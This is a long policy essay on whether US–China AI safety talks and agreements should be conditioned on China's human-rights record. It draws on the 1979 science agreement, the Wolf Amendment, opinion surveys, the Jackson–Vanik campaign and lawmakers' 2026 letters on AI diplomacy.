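President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979. It sets common terms for projects on subjects such as health, farming, the environment and nuclear safety, but does not oblige either country to do any particular research. About 30 protocols between agencies and 40 further agreements fall under it. The agreement is not a treaty, so the Senate has never had to approve it.

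The US–China science and technology agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024, while the two governments were still negotiating new terms. On 13 December the State Department announced that both had signed a protocol to amend the agreement and extend it for five years. The department's description of the protocol covered researchers' safety, intellectual property and fairer sharing of data. Neither that description nor the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) mentions a human-rights clause.

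In September 2023 sixteen senators introduced a bill that would have required thirty days' notice to Congress before any renewal of the science and technology agreement with China, along with an account of human-rights concerns (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2023). The bill would also have revoked the existing agreement unless the State Department notified Congress about it within sixty days (ModernAction, *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2023*).

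A House committee unanimously approved a House version of the bill (Patrick and Han, *Bill to put US-China science pact under new scrutiny passes House committee*). The full House passed it on 9 September 2024, thirteen days after the agreement had lapsed. By then the notice period had been shortened to fifteen days. The Senate did not pass the bill before that Congress ended, so the State Department could sign the December protocol without meeting any of the bill's requirements.

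The House-passed text of U.S. Congress' *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024* (2024) included a nonbinding statement that an agreement should include human-rights protections and that joint projects should not enable abuses, "including the persecution of Uyghurs in Xinjiang". The binding part required the Secretary of State to explain how he would build such protections into the research. It did not let Congress reject a poor explanation, and it did not require China to improve its record before a renewal.

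This demand, which concerns what a project might be used for, is weaker than the one in section 902 but better suited to science. Chinese police scientists used DNA samples from an American geneticist's laboratory in research on identifying Uyghurs. A government can refuse to support such work while still studying influenza with Chinese doctors. A test of this sort would keep Americans from contributing to some abuses, but it would leave most prisoners no better off, since few abuses depend on joint research.

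An agreement on health cooperation also does not guarantee the benefit it promises. According to the House bill, China had reportedly withheld bird flu strains needed for American vaccines, despite its commitments on access for researchers. If China was already withholding the most useful material, the United States would lose less by ending the agreement over human rights.

### How a ban on contact reaches safety work

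The Office of Science and Technology Policy represents the United States in running the science agreement with China, but the Wolf Amendment bars it from spending money on bilateral work with China unless it certifies the activity. In May 2011, within weeks of the amendment's passage, the office's director, John Holdren, took part in talks with Chinese officials on innovation policy. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that Holdren's office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not constitutionally use the ban to stop the President's representatives from conducting diplomacy.

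The ban that covered Holdren's talks would also apply to talks about safety, which his were not, because it depends mainly on who is taking part. In China, the people who know most about a dangerous technology often work for the state. An American official who wants to discuss an accident must first decide whether the meeting is bilateral and whether the other participants count as "China". If the answers are unclear, cancelling is safest for him personally, because auditors may question him for holding the meeting but probably won't for missing it.

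A human-rights test also makes cooperation depend on who attends. The right person to call about an AI-enabled attack could be a public security official whom the United States has linked to repression. Under the Wolf Amendment's wording, NASA could not certify a meeting with that official, however urgent. Sending a deputy might satisfy the wording, but the deputy may lack the authority to make commitments.

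Legislators can reduce these drawbacks by writing exceptions for subjects as well as for people. The nuclear suspension of 1990 seems to have left room for one such exception. It barred the government from giving "specific authorization" for American help with Chinese nuclear projects, but Energy Department rules already gave general permission for help in a radiological emergency, and section 902 did not mention those rules. The Wolf Amendment has no emergency exception, and an accident may not leave the thirty days needed for a certification.

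An exception for safety is difficult to write because advice that makes a rocket or reactor safer can also make it work better. After Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, American companies helped investigate, and the US government later accused them of passing on knowledge useful for missiles. A workable exception would have to specify what people may discuss, and perhaps let them report urgent conversations afterwards. One 2026 bill would explicitly permit contacts with China on AI safety.

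## How much voters and organised groups insist on human rights

A president who signs a safety agreement with an abusive government suffers political damage at home, which the earlier worked example called L. The amount of damage depends on who objects. Most Americans tell pollsters that their government should promote human rights in China even if the country loses something by it. But support for the movement behind Jackson–Vanik, the best-known rights condition, came mainly from a small part of the electorate.

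### What people tell pollsters

In February 2021, 70 percent of American adults surveyed said the United States should "try to promote human rights in China, even if it harms ...", according to Pew Research Center's *Americans across both parties support promoting human rights in China*. Another 26 percent chose the alternative, which was to put stronger economic relations first, even if that meant not addressing human rights. The sample was 2,596 people, according to The Diplomat's *Americans Deeply Unhappy with China, New Survey Shows* (2021).

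According to Pew Research Center's *Pressing China on human rights*, almost equal shares of Republicans (72 percent) and Democrats (69 percent) favoured putting such pressure on China, one of the few issues on which conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats agreed.

People in other rich countries answered similarly. In New Zealand 80 percent chose human rights, the highest share in any country surveyed, according to Newshub's *New Zealanders overwhelmingly back promoting human rights in China* (2021). But 44 percent of New Zealanders thought strong economic ties with China mattered more than strong ties with the United States. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent held both views, and so were willing to damage economic ties they considered important.

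In a 2022 survey of about 25,000 adults in 19 countries, many of them European, respondents largely agreed that governments should put human rights before economic relations with Beijing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing’s human rights policies drive unfavourable views of China, Pew survey finds*. These answers are now several years old and come from a time when Xinjiang and Hong Kong were often in the news.

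The 70 percent figure is also weaker support for linkage than it looks. A government can "try to promote" human rights without making any deal depend on them. The question also mentioned harm to economic relations without saying how large it would be or who would bear it. People often approve of a policy until they learn what it would cost them. Wojtowicz and Hanania found in *Americans Support Foreign Aid, but Oppose Paying for It* that Americans in 2017 supported aid programmes but wanted to cut spending on them.

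Measures that require almost no sacrifice from Americans are more popular. In 2021, 84 percent favoured sanctions on Chinese officials responsible for abuses, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans and Human Rights in China*. A year later, only 56 percent said that China's treatment of minority groups was more than an internal Chinese matter. Unless opinion shifted a great deal in between, many people supported punishing officials for abuses without being sure that those abuses were a matter for the United States.

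The agreement between the parties also weakens when voters weigh rights against other goals. When Pew Research Center asked about foreign-policy priorities, limiting China's power was a top concern for Republicans, while human rights in general mattered more to Democrats. A Republican might therefore support a rights condition mainly to put pressure on China, and have less interest in imposing one on a friendly dictatorship.

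### What happens when a benefit is at stake

Survey experiments come closer to measuring what people would give up for human rights. Researchers give randomly assigned groups different versions of a story, then compare their answers to see the effect of the added information.

Putnam and Shapiro (2017), in *International Law and Voter Preferences*, surveyed 2,724 American adults in September 2007 about punishing Myanmar for forced labour. (Tonya Putnam is not the Robert Putnam who described the two-level game.) Some respondents read that officials paid the workers and that abuse was uncommon, while others read that the workers got no pay and often suffered abuse. The researchers also told some respondents that punishing Myanmar would hurt American strategic interests and the economy, told others that it would not, and gave the rest no information about either.

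On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for government action was 3.19 when the abuse was mild and 3.75 when it was severe. Support averaged 3.33 among people who read the warning about American interests and 3.58 among those who read nothing about interests, a difference less than half as large as the increase from severe abuse. But Americans needed little from Myanmar, and some respondents may have doubted that sanctions on it could hurt them much.

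Putnam and Shapiro also tested the argument, often used by rights campaigners, that the abuse breaks international law. It raised support for sanctions only when the abuse was mild. Adding that Myanmar had signed a treaty against forced labour made no difference. The legal argument also did not offset the effect of the warning. Support averaged 3.39 among people who read both, against 3.57 among people who read neither.

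*Voters Get What They Want (When They Pay Attention)* (Heinrich, Kobayashi and Long, 2018) asked about rewarding an abusive government instead of punishing one. In September 2015, 1,414 Americans recruited online read that the United States planned to give aid to a regime that "widely imprisons and tortures members of an ethnic and religious minority". Some read only this, while others also read that, according to officials, the aid secured cooperation vital to either American security or the American economy.

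People may not want to admit that they would give aid to a government that tortures people, in return for favours, so the researchers let them hide their answers. Each respondent tossed a coin in private. Those who got tails answered the question about aid, and those who got heads said which quarter of the year they were born in. Nobody could tell which question a particular person had answered. The researchers knew roughly how birthdays fall across the year, so they could subtract the expected birthday answers and estimate the overall split on aid.

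An estimated 70 percent of respondents strongly opposed the aid when no benefit was mentioned, compared with 46 percent when a security benefit was mentioned. An economic benefit also reduced opposition, though perhaps by less. The published estimates imply that the security benefit raised total support from about a tenth of respondents to about a quarter, still well short of a majority.

An earlier experiment had a different result. In a 2017 article, Allendoerfer reported that most of her American respondents wanted to cut aid to punish human-rights violators, and that the recipient's importance to the United States made little difference. She used a real country, Chad, and varied what she told respondents about its human-rights record and its value to the United States. Because of an error, she surveyed one of the six groups separately, so respondents were not randomly assigned to it.

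Heinrich and colleagues think the results may differ because Allendoerfer's respondents could not hide their answers, and because naming a real country may have prompted reactions unrelated to the experiment. If the first explanation is right, ordinary polls probably exaggerate how firmly people put human rights first. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

Military aid is a closer comparison for a safety agreement, because its stated purpose is security. In *Who Gets the Guns?*, Williamson (2025) ran an experiment on four surveys between 2016 and 2024. Respondents read about a friendly foreign government that wanted American money and training for its army. The government was either a democracy that respected human rights or an autocracy that violated them. Some respondents also read that its army was fighting a terrorist group that had killed Americans.

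The table shows the democracy's lead over the autocracy in support, in percentage points, first without the terrorist threat and then with it. Williamson counted people as internationalists if they wanted the United States to take a more active role in the world, and as isolationists if they did not.

| Survey | Respondents | Everyone | Internationalists | Isolationists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,000 | 29 → 21 | 35 → 14 | 26 → 26 |
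| 2017 | 1,000 | 25 → 18 | 30 → 14 | 19 → 21 |
| 2019 | 1,299 | 22 → 9 | 25 → 5 | 16 → 13 |
| 2024 | 3,958 | 18 → 9 | 15 → 6 | 18 → 10 |
| Combined | 7,257 | 21 → 12 | 21 → 8 | 19 → 15 |

Adding a terrorist threat to the story cut the preference for the democracy by a little under half overall, but people still cared who got the weapons. The fall from 29 points in 2016 to 18 in 2024 is not good evidence that Americans have stopped caring, because Williamson used different survey companies and the last sample included far more young adults.

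In the first three surveys, the threat affected internationalists much more than isolationists. This is a problem for rights campaigners, because internationalists are also the most likely to want the United States to promote democracy abroad. In each survey that included these questions, about 70 to 75 percent of internationalists supported both promoting democracy and working with autocracies against terrorists. But the difference between the two groups is less certain than the overall effect, because they reacted almost alike in 2024 and Williamson got the idea from exploring the first survey.

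Security arguments can also increase support for human rights. OpenGlobalRights' *To protect human rights abroad, preach to Trump voters* describes an experiment in which some Trump supporters read a warning from religious leaders that authoritarian governments produce extremists who attack the United States. Those who read it were 28 percentage points more likely to oppose aid to such governments. Opponents of a safety agreement could use a similar argument, as Sakharov did when he warned about trusting a closed and heavily armed state.

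Whether any of this affects policy may depend on how closely voters are watching. Heinrich and colleagues also compared American aid with recipients' human-rights records between 1982 and 2004. Among countries whose leaders the *New York Times* often mentioned, the United States gave less aid to abusive governments that offered it little. Each step down a nine-point human-rights scale went with a cut of 14 to 18 percent. Abusive governments useful to Washington seem to have escaped the cuts. The pattern was much weaker among countries that got little coverage.

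This fits the idea that governments follow voters when voters pay attention, but does not prove it. When the researchers counted only articles about human rights, aid to abusive governments that were less useful to the donor fell even where coverage was low, so officials may have had their own reasons for cutting it.

### The Soviet Jewry movement

Jews were about 3 percent of Americans in the early 1970s, and emigration from the Soviet Union did not directly affect most other voters. The movement for Soviet Jewish emigration made up for its small size by staying committed to that one issue for many years.

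The American campaign for Soviet Jews began with local groups. In 1963 members of a synagogue near Cleveland founded a council on Soviet antisemitism, and the next year Jacob Birnbaum started the Student Struggle for Soviet Jewry in New York. Local councils joined in 1970 to form the Union of Councils for Soviet Jews. The large established Jewish organisations worked through a separate body, which became the National Conference on Soviet Jewry in 1971. The Union of Councils and the student group usually wanted louder protest than the established organisations did. Nativ, an Israeli government office, quietly encouraged the campaign.

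The activists wrote handbooks for new local groups, demonstrated outside Soviet missions, and publicised the names and photographs of individual refuseniks, which gave supporters specific people to ask senators about. Avital Sharansky travelled the world campaigning for her imprisoned husband Anatoly, and even politicians who knew nothing of Soviet visa rules could understand her request. A small group, the Jewish Defense League, also used violence, which the main organisations rejected.

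Jackson went to the National Conference on his own initiative in September 1972 and asked its leaders to support his plan. Perle and Talisman, who drafted the amendment, were already congressional aides. George Meany's trade union federation, the AFL-CIO, also supported it, partly because Meany was strongly anti-communist. A senator could therefore please Jewish voters, union members and opponents of détente with one vote, at little risk of angering exporters, few of whom did much business with the Soviet Union.

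Nixon tried to separate the movement from Jackson. In April 1973 he invited Jewish leaders to the White House and told them that the Soviet government had stopped collecting the diploma tax. Some of the leaders hesitated because they did not want to oppose a president who supported Israel. Soviet Jewish activists then urged them to keep supporting the amendment, and the National Conference reaffirmed its support. People inside the Soviet Union had asked for the amendment, which made it harder for Nixon to say that it would hurt them.

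The movement still drew about 250,000 people to Washington in December 1987, the day before Gorbachev arrived for the summit. Less than six months later, only ten senators voted for Pressler's human-rights amendment to the missile treaty. The crowd showed that many Americans wanted Reagan to raise emigration with Gorbachev, but not that they wanted the Senate to risk the treaty over it.

Success divided the movement. In April 1993 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, asked Clinton to release his country from Jackson–Vanik permanently. Nearly 600,000 Jews had left the former Soviet Union since 1989. But when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the request, the Jewish groups disagreed, as JTA reported:

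- The National Conference accepted yearly waivers but opposed permanent release. It said that more than 200 refuseniks remained, most of them in Russia, because the authorities claimed they knew state secrets.
- The Union of Councils also opposed release. It pointed out that the offices that refused visas still existed and that no former Soviet republic had an emigration law that met international standards.
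- The American Jewish Congress wanted repeal. It argued that the law had done its job, and that minorities are usually safer when the economy is stronger.
- B'nai B'rith, a Jewish service organisation, lobbied members of Congress to keep the yearly waivers.

The opponents of releasing Russia from Jackson–Vanik had reasonable grounds, since two hundred people still could not leave and many Jews feared the nationalists and former Communists who threatened Yeltsin. But a group that exists to help refuseniks will naturally give more weight to the last few cases than the rest of the country does. Congress did not release Russia until 2012, for reasons that went well beyond the Jewish groups.

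### The weaker coalition on China

The campaign against China's trade status had more members and a less definite aim. Human-rights organisations wanted prisoners freed, supporters of Tibet wanted its culture protected, and religious conservatives objected to the persecution of Christians and to forced abortions. Trade unions cared about prisoners too, but they also wanted to protect American factory jobs, which freeing prisoners would not do.

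| | Soviet emigration, 1972–74 | China's trade status, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| What campaigners wanted | Exit visas | Prisoner releases, religious freedom, changes in Tibet, protection for American jobs |
| Voters with a personal tie | American Jews, well organised in several large states | Chinese Americans, who never organised around the issue to the same extent |
| Business | Favoured trade but had little to lose | Hundreds of companies lobbied for renewal |
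| Dissidents | Many refuseniks publicly backed the condition | Divided by 2000, when Wei Jingsheng opposed permanent status and Bao Tong supported it |

Chinese students in the United States could not vote, but they lobbied effectively after the Tiananmen killings. They were articulate, they had friends in danger, and Representative Pelosi took up their cause. Their clearest success came on a narrower issue than trade, when Congress passed a law in 1992 that let many of them stay in the United States permanently. Their request was specific, like the demand for exit visas, and Congress could grant it without Beijing's cooperation.

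Public opinion cannot explain why the Jackson–Vanik campaign got its law and the later campaign for conditions on trade with China did not. Americans were horrified by Tiananmen, and large majorities in the House voted for conditions in the following years. The China campaign failed because presidents resisted it and businesses cared about the result at least as much as the campaigners did. An AI safety agreement would differ from both cases, since it may have no exporters to lobby for it.

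### Would voters punish a safety agreement without rights terms?

None of these polls and experiments asked about an agreement to prevent accidents, so any answer is an extrapolation. Unlike aid, such an agreement need not give an abusive government money or weapons, so voters would probably not object to it more than they do to aid. Their opposition to aid also fell considerably when it brought a security benefit.

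The experiments may also overstate how persuasive the benefit would be in a real campaign. Putnam and Shapiro acknowledge that their respondents read claims about American interests that nobody disputed. In a real debate, opponents would say the other government will cheat, and a voter who believed them would see no benefit to weigh against the prisoners.

Past elections and polls give some reason to think that leaders lose few votes by signing agreements without human-rights terms. Nixon won 49 states less than six months after signing SALT I, which contained no such terms, and polls showed large majorities in favour of the INF Treaty. Voters had many other things on their minds, so this shows only that a president can sign such an agreement and still be re-elected.

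The Helsinki Final Act hurt Ford politically even though this agreement with the Soviet Union included human-rights terms. Americans with family ties to Eastern Europe thought it accepted Soviet control there, and at the 1976 Republican convention Reagan's supporters added a passage to the party platform attacking Ford's foreign policy. The human-rights terms did not satisfy people who opposed the whole agreement.

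A government may also be able to reduce L without asking for a concession. *How does shaming human rights violators abroad shape attitudes at home* reports two American survey experiments in which governments improved their image at home by criticising abuses abroad. If the same holds during safety talks, a president could sign the agreement, condemn the arrests in public, and recover some of the support he lost, though the condemnation would be less likely to help the prisoners.

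The evidence suggests that few voters would punish a government for a safety agreement without rights terms if they believed the agreement made them safer. A legislator has more to fear from an organised group, which can fund a rival or keep the issue in the news for years. A direct test would present people with the same safety agreement with and without a prisoner release, and tell some of them that insisting on the release could prevent the agreement.

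## AI safety talks with China and the demands of US lawmakers

In 2026 many members of Congress asked President Trump to discuss AI safety with China, many asked him to press China on human rights, and some asked for both. But in their prominent letters and statements, none of them seems to have called for linkage, which would have stopped the AI talks unless China treated people under its rule better.

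Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the talks at a summit in Beijing in May. By July, officials expected the first meeting in September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited the White House in late September, the two leaders agreed to create a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side said the dialogue would open in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments might discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state groups.

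### Requests for AI talks

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wanted the talks to stay narrow. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026) contains the letter he sent to five senior officials on 13 May, after the American company Anthropic had built Mythos, an AI system with advanced cyber capabilities. Banks thought it naive to seek a "grand bargain" or an arms-control treaty on AI. He wrote that China had often broken its commitments and that an AI agreement would be harder to monitor than a nuclear one. His test for what to ask of China was whether the United States should adopt the same policy for its own security, even knowing that China might cheat.

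Banks did not mention human rights, and his test almost rules out tying cooperation to them. If a safety measure is worth taking whatever China does, the United States can't credibly threaten to drop it over China's treatment of a prisoner.

Democrats asked for more. On 18 September, 29 House members led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four aims:

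- shared standards and red lines for AI safety;
- a permanent crisis channel, which the governments would also use to report anomalous events;
- action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties;
- discussions between American and Chinese AI researchers.

None of these aims concerns human rights. In the published excerpt, the members acknowledged "much we disagree on" but wanted the dialogue to be "focused and practical".

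Five days later, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. They also asked for a way to verify compliance and for him to consider a mutual pause in development. They compared the task to the nuclear agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached despite their differences. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) describes the letter in some detail and does not mention any human-rights condition.

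Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wanted a binding AI treaty. In late September he wrote to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. According to IANS, he asked what they planned for superintelligence, how they would shut down a system that escaped control, and whether they would accept independent inspections. He told them that refusing to slow down voluntarily would "only strengthen the case for a binding and enforceable AI treaty". He also accused the companies of involvement in human-rights abuses and censorship, but did not suggest that Washington should refuse to negotiate until they stopped.

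Margaret Brennan of CBS had already raised the conflict between these aims with Khanna on 20 September, pointing out that Chinese AI firms help the state commit abuses. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he replies that the first request is for Trump and Xi to reach an agreement that would ban AI that keeps improving itself and prevent people from using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons.

Senators who doubted the value of AI talks gave reasons other than human rights. In Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said China might not be a trustworthy partner and would probably use the talks to steal intellectual property. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks because he thought China faced threats from AI too.

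### Human-rights demands at the summits

At the same time, lawmakers pressed Trump about Chinese prisoners. In May the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a monitoring body Congress created in 2000, wrote a letter about the prisoners, and Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey introduced a House resolution. A resolution of one chamber cannot bind the President.

After the May summit, ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that Trump had won no concessions from Beijing. The *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, lists Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois among them. They faulted Trump for failing to secure the release of Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong publisher, and Ezra Jin, a pastor, but called dialogue with China "important to maintain".

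On 15 September Khanna and Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the China commission, held a "shadow hearing", an event with no formal powers that a minority party organises without the majority. They wanted Trump to put human rights on the agenda for Xi's visit. *Select Committee and Congressional Executive Commission on China Ranking Members* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) records their complaint that Trump had taken almost no human-rights agenda to Beijing in May. They said he had asked for the release of two prisoners and China had freed one.

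Yaqiu Wang, a rights advocate and researcher on China, did not ask for linkage in her main recommendations at the hearing either. She described the recent imprisonment of Chow Hang-tung, who had organised vigils in Hong Kong for the victims of Tiananmen. *Statement of Yaqiu Wang* (Wang, 2026) then lists the tools Congress already had, none of which would require the AI talks to stop: hearings on the administration's cuts to human-rights grants, money for new programmes, and sustained diplomatic attention to repression.

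### Lawmakers who asked for both

Several lawmakers worked on both human rights and AI. McGovern co-hosted the hearing on 15 September and signed the House letter on AI three days later. Greg Stanton of Arizona also signed the letter. He had spoken about Uyghurs and Tibetans at the hearing, according to IANS's *Democrats press Trump to raise Tibet, Uyghur human rights issue with Xi*. In the Senate, Van Hollen and Duckworth criticised Trump over the prisoners in May and asked for an AI agreement in September.

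Bera's case is less clear. He co-led the AI letter, and he is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that scheduled a 16 September hearing on Chinese and North Korean repression abroad (Legis1, *Transnational Repression by China, North Korea Under Scrutiny*, 2026). But the majority party decides which hearings a subcommittee holds, so the hearing is weak evidence of Bera's own priorities.

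| Date in 2026 | Who | Main request or complaint | Place of human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Senator Banks | Limited AI talks, but no arms-control treaty | Not mentioned |
| 15 May | Ten Democratic senators | Trump won no concessions and did not free prisoners | Separate demand |
| 15 September | Khanna, McGovern and others | Raise human rights with Xi | Separate demand |
| 18 September | 29 House Democrats | Regular AI talks and a crisis channel | Not among the four aims |
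| 23 September | 17 Democratic senators | A formal AI agreement with verification | None reported |
| Late September | Khanna | Safety information from Chinese companies; a treaty | Criticism, but no condition |

This pattern looks like Reagan's parallel-track approach to the Soviet Union, but it may not be deliberate. Members of Congress sign many letters, often drafted by different offices, and signing requires little of them. None of these lawmakers has yet had to vote on an AI agreement that doesn't free Chinese prisoners.

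The pattern also comes mostly from Democrats. Republicans criticised Xi's record in September, but they often concentrated on security. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, came closest to withholding something from Xi. According to Boston 25 News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome*, he said he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi for such a lavish visit. He called Xi a "brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator", but also hoped for progress in the discussions on AI.

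Statements after the midterm elections of 3 November fit the same pattern. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reports that James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the AI dialogue to continue and said that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn’t want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. Republican committee chairmen issued a joint report on 20 November. Its five findings concern American dependence on Chinese AI models, the security risks of those models, and the copying of American ones, and none concerns prisoners or the talks (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

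### The 2023 summit in Britain

British politicians argued more sharply over human rights and AI safety three years earlier. The government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister still in Parliament, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control.

Truss wanted China excluded and did not offer it a place in return for any reform. Her objection therefore goes further than linkage, which requires stating what a government must do to be admitted. Her objection was also about AI itself, unlike a demand to free a publisher.

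Sunak kept the invitation. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had argued that Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI if it excluded a leading country in the field. A Chinese vice-minister attended, and China signed the summit's declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. Sunak partly addressed concerns like Truss's by reserving some sessions on the second day for a smaller group of governments. Members of Parliament could criticize the guest list but had no vote on it.

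### What Congress could hold back

Congress has a similar problem with the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because a promise to keep talking does not require a vote in Congress. Trump could also veto a bill that made the talks conditional on human rights.

Congress would have more power over an agreement that restricted AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a disagreement among American experts about whether the talks should seek one. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to aim for agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries. The Brookings commentary argues against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. If that view prevails, there may never be an agreement for Congress to vote on.

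| What the United States could withhold | Who would probably judge China's conduct | Where Congress gets a vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks and exchanges of safety information | The President or an official named in a law | Spending laws, but not the decision to talk |
| A binding AI treaty | The Senate, or the President if the Senate demands a certification | Two-thirds consent in the Senate; laws to enforce it on American companies |
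| Advanced AI chips | The executive, under a test written by Congress | Export-control laws, subject to a veto |
| State visits and dinners | The President | None |

The lawmakers who most want an agreement with China are asking for the kinds that Congress could most easily tie to human rights. Khanna's treaty would need 67 votes if every senator were present, and any senator could make demands about prisoners in exchange for a vote. His proposed ban on self-improving AI would also have to bind American companies, which would normally require a law. Khanna already supports a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause some advanced AI development, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. A non-binding exchange of information would avoid both the treaty vote and the vote on a law, but it would not restrict anyone's AI development.

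The Wolf Amendment's human-rights test already applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, lists the office among nine American bodies with something to contribute on advanced AI, and China's police ministry among the Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject. If the office joins the AI safety talks, it might have to stay away from a meeting with police officials that the Treasury could attend. A 2026 bill, by contrast, would explicitly permit contacts with China on AI safety.

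The Asia Society paper also finds that no single American institution clearly controls the testing of AI models or the diplomacy over their risks. A human-rights condition would also require someone to judge whether China had met it. The officials running the talks would have a strong reason to find that China had done enough, but if Congress gave the decision to somebody else, the negotiators could not promise China that releasing prisoners would produce a deal.

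Advanced chips would be a much more valuable reward than talks, but Senate Democrats have opposed bargaining with them. In November 2025, Ron Wyden, Chuck Schumer and eight colleagues urged Trump to ensure that export controls were "no longer used as a bargaining chip" (Nextgov/FCW, *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade*, 2025). They were objecting to trade deals, but a senator who thinks selling a chip endangers national security would also have trouble justifying the sale in exchange for a prisoner's release.

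Any condition on the incident channel would also need an exception for emergencies. Congress could apply the condition only to longer-term cooperation, but China would still get the incident channel, which may be the part of the exchange it wants most.

### The case for a rights condition

One argument for linkage is that the United States should not trust China's promises on AI until China stops punishing people who spread unwelcome news. An AI agreement is worth little if a government can hide a breach or an accident, and outsiders often learn about these from insiders, including engineers who report that a model has behaved dangerously. Sakharov made a similar argument about the Soviet Union.

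The part about punishment is plausible. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about patients with the illness later named COVID-19. If staff at a Chinese AI laboratory fear similar treatment, they may hide an accident from the government, and Beijing could not then report it through the new channel.

But this argument supports only rights that would make an AI agreement safer, such as protection for engineers who report accidents. It doesn't support demanding Jimmy Lai's release, which would not help anyone inspect a data centre. Inspections might also reveal some of what engineers would otherwise have to report. Khanna wants international monitoring and checks at data centres that could show whether a company is training a model or only running one. He has also proposed working groups of American and Chinese scientists to develop verification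 tools, so these methods are evidently not ready yet. If they work poorly, an agreement will depend more on people who can speak freely.

A channel for reporting AI accidents requires less trust than a limit on AI development. If China doesn't report an accident, the United States is roughly where it would have been without the channel. The United States loses much more if it pauses its research and China secretly continues.

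Another argument is that an agreement can't pass at home without a rights concession. This is true only if Congress gets a vote, enough members would reject a deal without human-rights terms, and a concession China could plausibly make would win them over.

The evidence from 2026 is weak on all three. The dialogue does not require a vote. The doubters quoted above worried about cheating, theft and America's lead in AI, and releasing every person on a prisoner list would not ease any of those worries. Some of the members most active on human rights were asking for AI diplomacy without conditions. This could change if a treaty reached the Senate, where a few undecided members can demand a great deal. Wicker's description of Xi also suggests that some senators object to the nature of the regime, which a prisoner release would not change.

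The third argument is that a summit and a joint announcement give a ruler prestige and legitimacy. If American officials say nothing about his prisons, people in China and elsewhere may conclude that those officials no longer care. Pelosi told the September hearing that members of Congress name prisoners publicly so that the prisoners know the world has not forgotten them. Linkage would require Trump to raise the subject before he could conclude a deal.

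Trump could also raise human rights separately, and Congress can do so whether or not he does. But McGovern complains that Trump has largely abandoned that effort. According to the Democrats who organised the hearing, the administration has cut human-rights staff at the State Department and ended grants to groups that work on China. McGovern also said that the current Congress had sent the President no bills on human rights in China. It is hard to reassure supporters of linkage that officials will press China separately when those officials have cut much of the staff and funding for that work.

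This makes the legitimacy argument stronger than the other two, though it does not show that the AI talks are the right thing to withhold. Xi gets most of the prestige from state dinners and ceremonies, and very little from a meeting of engineers about AI escaping human control. Congress could also restore the human-rights programmes directly by funding them and requiring officials to spend the money.

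### The case against a rights condition

The main argument against linking the talks to human rights is that both countries lose if the talks fail. This argument depends on the assumptions that the talks would make Americans safer and that a human rights condition might cause China to leave.

Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An American government that cancelled the talks over human rights would also lose this information. But Blumenthal fears theft, and if he is right, the United States would lose little by staying away.

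How much either side would lose depends on what the talks produce. An exchange of views is worth less than a working agreement to stop dangerous experiments, so less is lost by refusing it, as in the earlier numerical example. But Beijing would also concede less to keep it.

Trump may not want a restrictive agreement. According to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, he wrote on the morning of the September summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly as it was, and that China felt the same. If he described both positions accurately, Congress would gain no leverage by threatening to block a strict AI treaty, because neither leader was seeking one.

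Opponents of linkage can also argue that Beijing would give up more by making the concession than it would gain from the deal. Whether that is true depends heavily on the demand. China can free a single pastor without changing how it governs. Wang told the September hearing that eight members of Beijing's Zion Church were still in custody after the previous year's crackdown. Releasing all of them and letting the church meet openly would be a larger concession. Allowing independent political organisation would threaten the Party's hold on power.

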